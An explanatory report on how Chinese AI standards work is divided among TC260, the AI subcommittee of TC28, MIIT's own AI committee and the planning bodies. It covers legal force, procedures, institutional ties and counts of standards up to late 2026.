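# How China divides AI standards work between TC260 and other bodies

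## Who may write an AI standard in China

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, service or method, such as how to label a computer-made picture or how to measure a server's performance. In China, several official bodies write standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A national committee on cybersecurity writes those on AI security, a subcommittee of another national committee covers AI in general, and the industry ministry has had its own AI committee since December 2024. A company that offers an AI service in China will come across documents from all three and has to work out who wrote them and which ones it must follow.

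Most AI standards in China are not binding by themselves. The basic statute is the Standardization Law. Its current text dates from November 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. SESEC, a project through which the European Commission and European standards bodies follow Chinese standardization, provides an English version in *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 2, companies must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. In practice, companies can still find a recommended standard hard to avoid.

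### The bodies

SESEC's *China's AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025) lists thirteen committees and alliances with some part in AI standards, including a subcommittee on smart household appliances. The table covers the most important ones, along with the government bodies and institutes behind them. A national standard applies across the country and needs approval from the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). A sector standard comes from one ministry and covers that ministry's industry.

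| Body | Parent | Kind of output | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Standardization Administration of China | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Approval of national standards; oversight of national committees | All fields |
| CAC, Cyberspace Administration of China | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Regulations; proposals for mandatory standards; guidance to TC260 | Internet, data, online content |
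| MIIT, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State Council (the cabinet) | Sector standards; proposals for mandatory standards | Manufacturing, communications, electronics |
| TC260, national committee on cybersecurity | SAC | National standards; practice guides | Cybersecurity, data security, AI security |
| The AI subcommittee (TC28/SC42) | TC28, SAC's committee on information technology | National standards | AI in general |
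| The General Group (National AI Standardization General Group) | SAC | Plans and coordination | The whole system of AI standards |
| MIIT/TC1, AI Standardization Technical Committee | MIIT | Sector standards | AI in MIIT's industries |
| CESI, China Electronics Standardization Institute | MIIT | Secretariat work and drafting | Electronics and information technology |
| CAICT, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | MIIT | Research; daily work of MIIT/TC1 | Communications and information technology |

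### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators choose between them case by case. On 27 June 2026, SAC (国家标准委) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards in a single notice, and 26 of the titles contain *anquan*. An English speaker would say "safety" for the hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs on the list. SAC's official English title for the first item, which concerns AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), uses "security".

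The English word "security" can therefore mislead readers about what a committee covers. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI are called "security" requirements in English, but *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) lists their main risks as content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of a specific service such as medical information. Few of these are computer security risks in the usual sense. A remit over AI *anquan* is wide, and its limits are hard to tell from the name.

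### The kinds of standard, from the most binding down

**Mandatory national standards** carry the prefix GB. They cover health, life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. SAMR's *Measures for Mandatory National Standards* (强制性国家标准管理办法, 2020) set out the procedure. The ministry responsible for the subject proposes the standard, organizes the drafting, consults the public and arranges the technical review. SAC decides whether to approve the project, numbers the standard and issues it on the State Council's authority. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that does not meet the standard. A firm that does so faces civil liability and administrative penalties, and in serious cases prosecution.

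Article 8 of those measures requires each mandatory standard to have a named enforcing department, which must already have a law or regulation under which it can deal with violations. This keeps the category small, because a ministry without such enforcement power cannot get a mandatory AI standard approved.

The AI agent standard of June 2026 shows how the work is divided. CAC is the department in charge, listed in SAC's notice under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. TC260 is commissioned to do the technical work. The drafters are the telecoms operator China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre, and they have 18 months. MIIT is in charge of 21 of the other 28 standards in the notice, most of them on farm and woodworking machinery. The foreword of a finished mandatory standard can name only the responsible department, but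 SAC's public standards platform lists the drafters.

**Recommended national standards** (GB/T) make up most of what the national AI committees write. Anyone may suggest one. Under SAMR's *Measures for National Standards* (国家标准管理办法, 2022), the technical committee for the field sends a proposal it supports to a ministry or industry association for checking, then applies to SAC for approval. SAC normally opens the proposed project to public comment for at least 30 days. If SAC approves the project, the committee has 18 months, extendable by six, to draft the text, open it to comment (usually for at least 60 days), and review it at a meeting. The ministry or association then checks the result, and SAC approves it. The ministry has a larger role in mandatory standards, where it runs the drafting.

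**Guidance documents** (GB/Z) are for developing technology that SAC wants to steer. The measures contain no separate procedure for them and no duty to follow them. National documents of all three kinds often come out in one batch. *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (National Business Daily, 每经网, 2026) reports that SAMR approved 515 together in October 2026. It identifies ten as mandatory, on subjects such as fire protection, urban rail noise and pressure cookers. It groups 16 standards on AI and robots separately, some of them on the *anquan* of AI systems, and does not call these mandatory, so they are presumably recommended.

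**Sector standards** need no approval from SAC. A ministry plans, drafts and issues them, and files each one with SAC within 60 days. MIIT uses the prefix YD for communications standards and SJ for electronics standards. Sector standards are recommended unless a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise, and a ministry may not use them to create licences or qualifications.

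**Association standards** come from industry associations, learned societies, chambers of commerce and technology alliances. Members follow them by agreement, and outsiders can choose to use them. SAC can turn a successful one into a national standard. It also supervises how associations work. In June 2026, a draft national standard on good practice for associations was out for comment, according to TMTPost (钛媒体), *国家标准委：今年我国已发布1928项国家标准* (2026).

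**Practice guides** are not among the types of standards listed in the law. TC260's secretariat issues them itself, under numbers that begin with TC260-PG, and they have no legal force of their own. They are useful largely because they are quick to produce.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Regulation is the main route. In March 2025, CAC, MIIT and two other departments issued measures that require labels on AI-generated content. SESEC's 2025 overview lists two TC260 documents that support them: GB 45438-2025, a mandatory labeling standard in effect since 1 September 2025, and a practice guide on the codes that service providers put in the labels. The guide itself is voluntary, but providers must label their output, and the guide sets out how to write the codes.

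The 2024 requirements for generative AI are a similar case. SESEC calls them a technical document, while Zhu calls them a national standard. The difference matters less than it seems to, because their substance comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI that seven departments issued in 2023. A provider that ignores the document must still meet the measures and persuade the regulator that its own method is as good as the one in the document.

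A company can also bind itself to a voluntary standard. Under Article 27 of the Standardization Law, it must disclose which standards it follows, and its products must then meet them. If they do not, the company is liable in civil law.

Procurement is a softer way to make a recommended standard compulsory. SAMR encourages the use of recommended national standards in government purchasing, infrastructure and basic public services, and a supplier has little choice but to follow one once a buyer writes it into a tender. Testing can have the same effect. GB/T 45288.2-2025, for instance, covers metrics and methods for evaluating large AI models, and it becomes compulsory for a sale when the customer asks for results by that method. It is hard to judge how often this happens with AI standards.

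SAC can also change a standard's status. In September 2026 SAMR announced that it would turn recommended standards that concern *anquan* into mandatory ones during the 2026–2030 plan (National Business Daily, *市场监管总局：将制修订不少于2万项国家标准*, 2026). It aims to write or revise at least 1,000 mandatory standards across all fields. AI companies therefore have reason to read recommended security standards as possible drafts of mandatory ones.

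### Committees and secretariats

SAC sets up a national technical committee for each field, with members from the interested parties. For recommended standards the committee drafts, consults, reviews, and later checks whether the text is still fit for use. For mandatory standards it works only if a ministry engages it. (SESEC's translation of the law has "shall" on this point, but SAMR's measures leave the ministry free to choose.)

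A subcommittee does the same for one part of a field. In 2025, SESEC counted 62 expert members, 602 member organizations and 27 working groups in the AI subcommittee. In each working group, specialists on one subject, such as chips or mining, prepare the technical work. SAC's project plans show who is responsible for each standard. SAC's plan of June 2025 (国家标准化管理委员会), which covers 256 recommended standards, has columns for the supervising department, the committee in charge and a second committee, so two committees can formally share a project.

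The secretariat is a committee's permanent office, based in a host institute. The marine survey subcommittee's secretariat rules, *全国海洋标准化技术委员会海洋调查技术与方法分技术委员会秘书处工作细则*, come from a different field but describe the arrangement in detail. The secretariat handles all daily business. The host houses, funds and manages it, and includes its work in the institute's own plan. The host also assigns the staff and nominates the secretary-general, subject to approval by the supervising agency and SAC. The national committee on mechanical energy storage has a similar setup. Under its founding plan, *第一届全国机械储能标准化技术委员会（SAC/TC622）组成方案*, a research institute of China Southern Power Grid runs the secretariat and supplies the secretary-general, and the chair comes from the power company itself.

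A secretariat cannot adopt a standard alone, but its staff work on standards every day, while most members have other jobs. The staff are therefore well placed to see proposals early, shape the agenda and know which drafts are in trouble. CESI, which belongs to MIIT, is in this position on both TC260 and the AI subcommittee because it runs their secretariats. Zhu concludes that AI standards work in China centres on CESI, but also finds that research institutes and private companies do the drafting, so CESI probably has more control over procedure than over technical content.

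Ministries can set up their own committees for sector standards, such as MIIT/TC1. These committees have a different chain of command. Under the transport ministry's (交通运输部) *交通运输行业专业标准化技术委员会管理办法*, for example, the ministry creates, reorganizes and abolishes its committees, which draft and review its sector standards. They may also work on national standards if commissioned.

### The rule that limits sector standards

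A ministry can issue a sector standard without SAC's approval, so it could in principle write its own version of any standard. The main check on this is in SAMR's *Measures for Sector Standards* (行业标准管理办法), issued on 28 November 2023. They took effect on 1 June 2024, replacing rules from 1990.

Under Article 3, a ministry may not write a sector standard where a recommended national standard already exists, where the requirement crosses departments or industries, or for general products and services. Article 12 of the Standardization Law had already set the first limit by confining sector standards to gaps in the recommended national ones. For AI, the cross-industry limit matters more, because a definition of machine learning, a test for large models or a security baseline for chatbots is useful to banks, hospitals and factories alike. Read literally, the rule leaves all of these to the national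 committees and limits MIIT to AI in its own industries.

SAMR backed the rule with several checks:

- Before a project starts, the ministry must look for overlaps. A recommended national standard blocks the project, and so does a related standard that is only at the planning stage.
- When a corresponding national standard takes effect, the ministry must withdraw its sector standard.
- If a ministry breaks Article 3, SAC can demand an explanation, set a deadline and then repeal the standard by public notice.
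- If standards merely overlap or fit badly together, SAC and the ministry propose a merger, revision or repeal, which the ministry carries out. Where it does not, SAC negotiates, and a State Council coordination mechanism is the last resort.

The rule is weaker than this list suggests, because the measures contain no test for when a requirement crosses industries, and the ministry makes the first judgment about its own project. Timing also matters a lot. A committee can keep a ministry out of a subject by registering a national project early, even before drafting begins. If the ministry moves first, its standard can be in use for a year or two before a national one replaces it. Replacement may even suit the ministry, because SAMR also plans to convert sector standards into national ones, and the sector text is then the obvious first draft.

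Article 14 likewise says that a ministry should not set up a new committee for sector standards where an existing national committee can meet the industry's needs. Whether the existing committee can do so is again debatable. MIIT set up MIIT/TC1 six months after the article took effect, when TC260 and the AI subcommittee were already working on AI.

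## TC260 and the AI subcommittee of TC28

TC260 covers the *anquan* (safety and security) of AI, while the AI subcommittee covers AI as a whole, from terminology to server speed. Both bodies write national standards, so the limits on sector standards don't divide the work between them.

Each also has a counterpart within ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the two main international standards organizations. China takes part in SC 27, on information security and privacy, through TC260, and in SC 42, on AI, through the AI subcommittee.

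| | TC260 | The AI subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security and safety of AI, alongside cybersecurity and data security | AI in general: terms, techniques, hardware, products, management, trustworthiness |
| Government patron | CAC, which guides the work and supplies the chairman | MIIT, which administers the parent committee, TC28 |
| International counterpart | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
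| Force of output | Mostly recommended standards and voluntary guides, with a few mandatory standards tied to CAC rules | Recommended standards and guidance documents |

The two bodies' subjects overlap more than the table shows. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists risk management, trustworthiness and governance within the AI subcommittee's scope. All three are close to safety, so many topics could go to either body.

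### TC260's work on AI since 2019

TC260 worked on information security before it took up AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) acknowledged that China had no established security standards for AI itself. The committee's existing standards covered particular uses, such as iris and fingerprint recognition, and supporting fields, such as personal data. According to SESEC (2020), 29 companies and institutions compiled the paper, including CESI, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba.

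The white paper treated AI security as part of cybersecurity, which traditionally concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI, it added controllability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness (whether a system keeps working under interference or unusual inputs). Under this definition, TC260's remit includes discrimination by a model as well as tampering by an attacker.

They also outlined six categories of future standards: foundations; data, algorithms and models; technology and systems; management and services; testing; and products. They recommended that TC260 take account of definitions from the General Group and international bodies rather than invent its own vocabulary.

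The next big step was the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) describes two groups of risks. Some are inherent in models, data and systems, while others arise when people use AI and affect networks, the physical world, people's thinking or ethics.

TC260 then began turning the catalogue into a work program. In January 2025 it published a draft AI security standards system, whose annex matches the framework's risks to standards. According to SESEC (2025), it had by then published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three implementation guides on AI security. One mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guide were in progress. An earlier version of the system listed 43 current and planned projects, so most of the program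 was still unfinished.

Comments on the draft closed on 21 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* lists no later adoption. TC260 has still continued work on the standards, and several on labeling AI-generated content were in force by the autumn.

Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. New or expanded topics include open-source models, job losses, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. Version 2.0 also has a method for grading risk by a system's level of intelligence, its use, and the scale of that use.

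Ten days later, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading. By spring 2026, a draft method for classifying and grading the security of AI applications had reached the comment stage, according to the meeting agenda in SESEC (2026). This is presumably the same project. If so, an idea from a voluntary framework became a draft national standard in about six months.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, although it has an official English translation and refers to China's diplomatic initiative on AI governance. They think so partly because TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week and because the first version led to Chinese standards. The grading project supports their view.

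TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026) reports that it keeps the basic structure but updates the list of risks and revises the countermeasures.

### Working Group 9

For most of this period, TC260 had no working group for AI. SESEC lists seven working groups at TC260's September 2025 meetings, on subjects such as cryptography, data security and emerging technologies. TC260 announced Working Group 9 (WG9), on AI security, on 20 March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). It formally set up the group at its Standards Week in Zhuhai, which began on 31 March.

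According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, WG9's job is to survey AI security standards and their trends, propose a framework for them, and write the standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. WG9 started with 89 member organizations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

SESEC sees the foreign members as a sign of growing international engagement. It may be overstating the growth, since IBM's Chinese company had already helped write the 2019 white paper. Membership does let a foreign company see drafts early and comment on them.

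At its first meeting, WG9 discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards under development. The topics included government use of large models, the detection of AI-generated content, and AI applications that involve minors. The second meeting took place in Shanghai on 12–13 May. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports more than 350 participants from over 200 organizations and 16 proposed national standards on the agenda.

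WG9 held its third meeting on 18 July at Zhou's laboratory. Drafts in six areas were then close to public comment, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见*, from 每日新闻摘录 (2026), a news digest on the Sina portal.

Some AI work stays outside WG9. The data security group, WG8, is considering guidelines on AI users' personal information. Under the proposal, users would need no more than four clicks to opt out of having their data used for training, and deleted data would no longer appear in a system's answers.

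TC260 also issues shorter documents of its own. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes one such draft, with a comment deadline of 26 April. On 29 July, TC260 released draft practice guides on AI browsers and on interaction between AI agents. USITO (2026), a trade association for American technology companies in China, gives 12 August as the deadline for comments. That allowed two weeks for comments, compared with the usual 60 days for a recommended national standard.

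### From a CAC rule to a TC260 standard

Many of TC260's AI standards fill in the details of a CAC rule. The generative AI measures of 2023 are an early example, and SESEC matches their articles to individual standards projects. Article 7 requires lawful sources and better quality for training data, and TC260 turned this into a specification, GB/T 45652-2025. Developers can check their data against the specification more easily than against the article.

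In that case the standard came about two years after the rule. For AI companions, which imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users, TC260 began work before the rule was final:

1. **September 2025: a risk in the framework.** Version 2.0 listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products. Carnegie Endowment (2026) links this to Chinese policy discussions of the American service Character.AI.
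2. **December 2025: a draft rule.** CAC published draft interim measures on human-like AI services. The plan was to develop a mandatory standard in parallel, so that the two would match.
3. **Spring 2026: a proposed standard.** WG9 discussed the proposal at its first meeting. It has a basic and an enhanced level, and covers data security, content safety and risk management. Participants debated how finely to classify services, how to protect children, and how users could delete what a companion remembers about them.
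4. **10 April 2026: the final rule.** CAC issued the measures with the planning commission (NDRC), MIIT, the public security ministry and SAMR, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.
5. **15 July 2026: the rule in force.** Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) confirms that the measures took effect on this date.
6. **April 2027: the expected standard.** The drafters first have to revise their text to fit the final measures. WG9's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027.

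The last date looks optimistic, because the drafters of the AI agent standard have 18 months and the companion standard raises equally difficult questions. Even on WG9's schedule, providers have to comply with the measures for about nine months before they can read the standard.

TC260 can cover such gaps with practice guides. In November 2025, CAC proposed a security label for internet-connected products, with consumer cameras as the first category. TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the basis for testing cameras. Within weeks, a national standard based on the guide was proposed.

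CAC seems to use TC260's yearly frameworks and binding regulation together, with TC260 working on both. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in September 2025 that CAC was in no hurry to write new binding AI rules and was keeping its influence through the frameworks. But three months later CAC published the companion measures, a draft binding rule on a risk from the latest framework.

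### What the AI subcommittee produces

The AI subcommittee held its first plenary on 6 August 2020 and set up a working group on basic standards the same day. CESI leads the group, with deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. SESEC lists terminology, management systems and the handling of SC 42 business among the group's duties.

Industrial applications have since become a larger part of the subcommittee's work. SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) shows that 12 of the 27 working groups were set up in 2024, 10 of them for particular industrial applications. The subcommittee planned to add more groups in 2026, with leading companies from fields such as petrochemicals, machinery and vehicles.

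Even within TC28, the AI subcommittee shares AI work with other groups. In 2025 the subcommittee had a working group on embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. By mid-2026, TC28 had a new group on the same subject, WG 41, directly under it. TC28's operating systems group also writes requirements for AI operating systems.

**Chips and servers.** Software written for one maker's AI chip often needs changes before it will run on another's. This is a serious problem for China, which wants to replace foreign chips with chips from several domestic suppliers. GB/T 45280-2025 therefore sets common interfaces for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing in AI systems. The two published parts of GB/T 45401 cover how to share work among devices, and GB/T 45087-2025 sets out how to test the performance of AI servers.

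SAC hopes the server tests will help the industry grow in a more coordinated way, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. Where chip technology is still changing quickly, the working groups prefer guidance documents, which are faster to write than full standards.

**Smart devices.** GB/Z 177-2026 sets out how to grade a device's intelligence. Its nine parts are a reference framework, general requirements, and criteria for phones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and headphones. CESI officials said in December 2025 that without a common scale, buyers could not tell how intelligent a product really was. SAC wants the grades to expose "pseudo-smart" products and to help the government apply its support policies for the industry.

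The series is only guidance, but a grade linked to government support could matter a great deal to a manufacturer. Experts on the project said the series might later become a recommended or even a mandatory standard. SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* advises foreign companies not to judge Chinese standards by their current category alone. This seems sensible, although nobody can yet say how many guidance documents SAC will convert.

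The subcommittee is also working on a maturity model, known as AIMM, for assessing how well a company uses AI. It covers strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. The project to make it a national standard began in October 2025 and builds on an association standard from January 2025. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the project's leaders. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that CESI and partners published an AIMM framework there.

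SESEC expects AIMM to become a key benchmark for a company's capability and market position, so some of the companies helping to draft it stand to gain from a good score. It is normal for companies to help draft standards, but they have a stronger incentive to shape a standard in their own favor when it ranks companies than when it defines a term.

Most of the subcommittee's standards help buyers and suppliers compare products or make them work together. TC260's standards more often set conditions that a provider has to meet before or while it offers a service. This explains much of the difference in legal force, because CAC has little reason to make a server speed test mandatory but much more reason to mandate a standard for how AI companions treat children.

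### The link to international standards

Through the AI subcommittee, China has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and AI management systems, but it does not copy everything. GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing how well an organization manages AI risk, draws on an international standard to describe the process but has its own assessment model.

Chinese experts also influence SC 42's work. In December 2025, they led two of its working groups, on data and on computational approaches. They had led the publication of six international standards and were working on five more. China had 106 registered experts in July 2025. In November 2026, China National Radio's website reported 155 registrations across all of SC 42's working groups, though some people may be counted more than once.

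TC260's international work has received less attention but is growing. More than 30 foreign experts who were registered with SC 27 and SC 44, a subcommittee on consumer protection and privacy, attended TC260's September 2025 meetings in Kunming, where SC 27's chairman gave a talk. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a study group to compare Chinese and international standards and prepare Chinese proposals.

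International standards work is divided slightly differently. SC 42 also works on AI risks, including Chinese-led guidance on generative AI, so the AI subcommittee handles some safety questions there that TC260 would claim in China.

### SAMR, MIIT and CAC

Some sources place the AI subcommittee under SAMR and others under MIIT, and both are correct because the two bodies have different roles. SAMR has formal authority through SAC, while MIIT administers TC28. SESEC describes the committee as jointly guided by SAC and MIIT. The head of SAC and an MIIT vice minister spoke at its May 2026 plenary.

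SAMR has the same formal authority over TC260. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a TC260 draft from TC260's website, but only SAMR and SAC appear as its authors. SAMR also presents China's international work as its own. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) credits SAMR with leading 29 general standards and coordinating 15 technical bodies on 49 others. Calling a committee "under SAMR" is therefore accurate but tells a reader little about who sets its priorities, because the ministry behind the committee matters more.

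For TC260, this body is CAC. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, chairs the committee, and CAC guided all three versions of the framework. The national computer emergency response centre organized the drafting of version 2.0. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology support centre.

CESI, an MIIT institute, runs the secretariats of both TC260 and TC28's AI subcommittee. One of its vice presidents, Fan Kefeng, is also secretary-general of TC28. In TC260, a CESI researcher chairs the new study group on international standards, and another CESI vice president explained a new mandatory standard to the spring 2026 plenary.

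The history of the companion standard suggests that MIIT does not control TC260 from within. CAC chose the subject, wrote the rule and settled its final text with four other departments, and the drafters must now adjust the standard to fit the rule. A secretariat can affect how quickly and how well they do this, but it cannot easily take the work in a direction that CAC opposes. The chair of WG9, which does the technical work, also comes from outside CESI.

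CESI's position is useful to MIIT mainly as a source of information. Its staff see TC260's proposals and the AI subcommittee's plans at the same time, so they can notice when two projects overlap. They can also learn early which parts of the AI industry CAC intends to regulate.

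## How the General Group and MIIT plan and add to the work

TC260 and the AI subcommittee share decisions about which national standards China needs with government departments and the General Group. The departments issue guidelines that divide AI into subjects, and the General Group helps turn those subjects into a list of planned standards. MIIT plays a large part in this planning and adds sector standards through its own committee, MIIT/TC1.

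### The General Group

SAC set up the General Group in 2018, according to the introduction to the English translation of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). CESI was already organizing much of the work on AI standards by then. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) calls CESI the main player in Chinese standards for information and communications technology. In January 2018, CESI published an earlier white paper on AI standards, with contributions from more than two dozen companies, associations and academic organizations.

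According to SESEC, the General Group develops the national system of AI standards and related policy measures, and coordinates what the standards cover and who is responsible for them. If two committees both planned a test for large models, for instance, the group would be the natural body to notice the overlap.

SESEC does not name the group's members or mention any power to settle disputes between committees. When TC260 and the AI subcommittee want the same project, SAC presumably decides, since it approves all national standards.

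CESI probably does much of the group's daily work. It compiled the 2021 white paper, with the General Group and the AI subcommittee as "guidance units". CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) also covers the whole country's work. SESEC credits the list of planned standards to the General Group and the AI subcommittee together and does not mention TC260, which has its own draft plan. The General Group therefore seems closer to the AI subcommittee than to TC260.

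### The 2020 and 2024 guidelines

Five bodies issued SAC's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020): SAC, CAC, the planning commission (NDRC), the science ministry and MIIT, in that order. The guidelines had eight parts, the last on security and ethics. The five bodies wanted early research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards and a platform for testing them by 2023.

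Only four bodies, without the science ministry, issued the next edition, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), dated 5 June 2024. MIIT was now listed first, followed by CAC, NDRC and SAC. MIIT had also led the drafting, since its science and technology department alone published the draft in January 2024, with two weeks for comments.

MIIT's lead shows in the content. The new title refers to the AI "industry", and one of the seven parts deals mainly with manufacturing:

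- **Basic standards:** terms, reference architectures, testing, management and sustainability.
- **Basic support:** data, chips, sensors, computing equipment and software.
- **Key technologies:** twelve fields, including large models, AI agents and embodied AI.
- **Products and services:** robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans and AI services.
- **New-style industrialization:** AI in manufacturing, from product design to operations management, and in the raw materials, consumer goods and equipment industries.
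- **Industry applications:** eleven fields, such as finance, healthcare and education.
- **Safety and governance:** the *anquan* of AI, along with its ethics and reliability.

Other differences come from technical change. In 2020 brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and virtual reality had separate categories. The 2024 guidelines drop those categories and add large models, agents and embodied AI.

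The safety half of "safety and governance" covers the whole life of an AI system. It lists basic standards, data, algorithms and models, networks and systems, management and services, testing, safety labels, content identifiers, and products and applications. This is nearly the same as the six categories in TC260's 2019 white paper, with labels and identifiers added. The drafters probably took the list from TC260's work, although they do not mention the committee.

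The governance half is harder to assign to one body. It includes robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethical review. TC260's white paper had counted robustness and fairness as part of AI security, but trustworthiness and governance are also within the AI subcommittee's scope.

The 2024 guidelines put some safety topics outside the section on safety. Detection of faked speech is under speech technology, and evaluation of generated content is under large models. A committee that works on either topic can therefore treat it as a technical matter rather than a safety one.

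For 2026, the guidelines call for more than 50 new national and sector standards, and for China to help write at least 20 international ones. They also call for more than 1,000 companies to promote and apply AI standards. They set no separate target for safety standards and don't divide the 50 between national and sector standards.

The guidelines don't assign any of the seven parts to a named committee. They call only in general terms for better technical organizations and more cooperation across industries. This leaves MIIT, CAC and SAC free to argue over individual projects, and it allowed MIIT to set up another committee.

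CESI had a strong influence on the 2024 guidelines. In July 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV interviewed Dong Jian, director of CESI's information technology research centre, as a main drafter. Dong said that safety and governance standards could set technical red lines, and that standards help set the threshold for entering a market. Yang Lei, a deputy director of the same centre, presented the AI subcommittee's work at its December 2025 meeting. According to SESEC, the guidelines are the main guiding document for that work, so the same centre helped write the plan and is helping to carry it out.

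No newer edition seems to have replaced the 2024 guidelines. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated them, had not seen a 2025 edition by October 2025. The targets run only to 2026, so a new edition would be due soon. In spring 2026 SAMR and NDRC issued guidelines on measuring AI systems, which do not replace the plan for standards. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes the measurement guidelines as a response to unclear parameters, inconsistent methods and untraceable results.

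### What the totals count

Chinese officials and outside observers give very different totals for AI standards, because they count different things.

| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 280 | Standards in the national plan: 83 national, 197 sector |
| December 2025 | 344 | Standards in the same plan: 136 national, 208 sector |
| April 2026 | 23 | Sector standards issued from MIIT/TC1's work |
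| June 2026 | Over 40 | National AI standards published since the start of 2025 |
| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key standards" for AI, without a breakdown |
| November 2026 | 78 | International AI standards whose development China has led |

SESEC's totals of 280 and 344 describe a plan, and a standard can be on the list long before it is published. Planners added 64 standards in the second half of 2025, during MIIT/TC1's first year. Of these, 53 were national standards, which reduced the share of sector standards from 70% to 60%.

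The figure of nearly 200 AI standards comes from MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin, quoted in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). He did not separate national from sector standards, and the figure probably covers finished standards of both kinds. It is plausible, because a database that MIIT/TC1 released in December 2025 already contained about 200 domestic AI standards.

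By the middle of 2026, China appears to have met the target of 50 new standards. Yicai, a financial news outlet, reported in June that China had published more than 40 national AI standards since 2025. Adding the 23 sector standards from MIIT/TC1 gives more than 60, not counting any from the second half of 2024. The target was not very demanding, given how many standards the planners had on their list.

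*我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang Yueyang, 2026) reports that China is leading work on 78 international AI standards. It places the 29 general ones in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and reports that SAMR works with MIIT on them. The international total is the easiest to misread because some of the 78 are at an early stage. Science and Technology Daily mentions a newly approved project on AI in running smart cities and the first published part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance.

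The 78 also go far beyond the AI subcommittee's work in SC 42, where its experts had led 11 standards, finished or not, by December 2025. At the same press conference, SAMR gave a separate figure of 78 for the Chinese national AI standards being translated into 12 other languages. Only the first 15 foreign-language versions have come out.

### MIIT's own committee

MIIT published its plan for an AI committee on 1 July 2024, one day before the 2024 guidelines appeared on the central government's website. It announced the committee in mid-December and held the first meeting in Beijing on 27 December. Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reports that the members approved a charter, rules for the secretariat, drafting procedures and priorities for 2025. According to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025), MIIT had never set up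 a technical committee of this kind before.

The founding plan gave MIIT/TC1 a broad scope. Four areas would cover terminology, testing, datasets, hardware, software, large models and the management of AI applications. A fifth, "safety governance", included AI risks and ethics, as well as data security and information security, which are central to TC260's work.

MIIT described the scope more narrowly when it announced the committee. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) lists testing, operations, datasets, hardware, software platforms, large models, application development and AI risk, but not terminology, ethics, data security or information security. MIIT may have cut those four subjects to avoid a conflict with the national committees, or it may have just shortened the list. Either way, MIIT/TC1 can work on AI risk only through sector standards,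 which SAMR's rules don't allow to cover cross-industry subjects.

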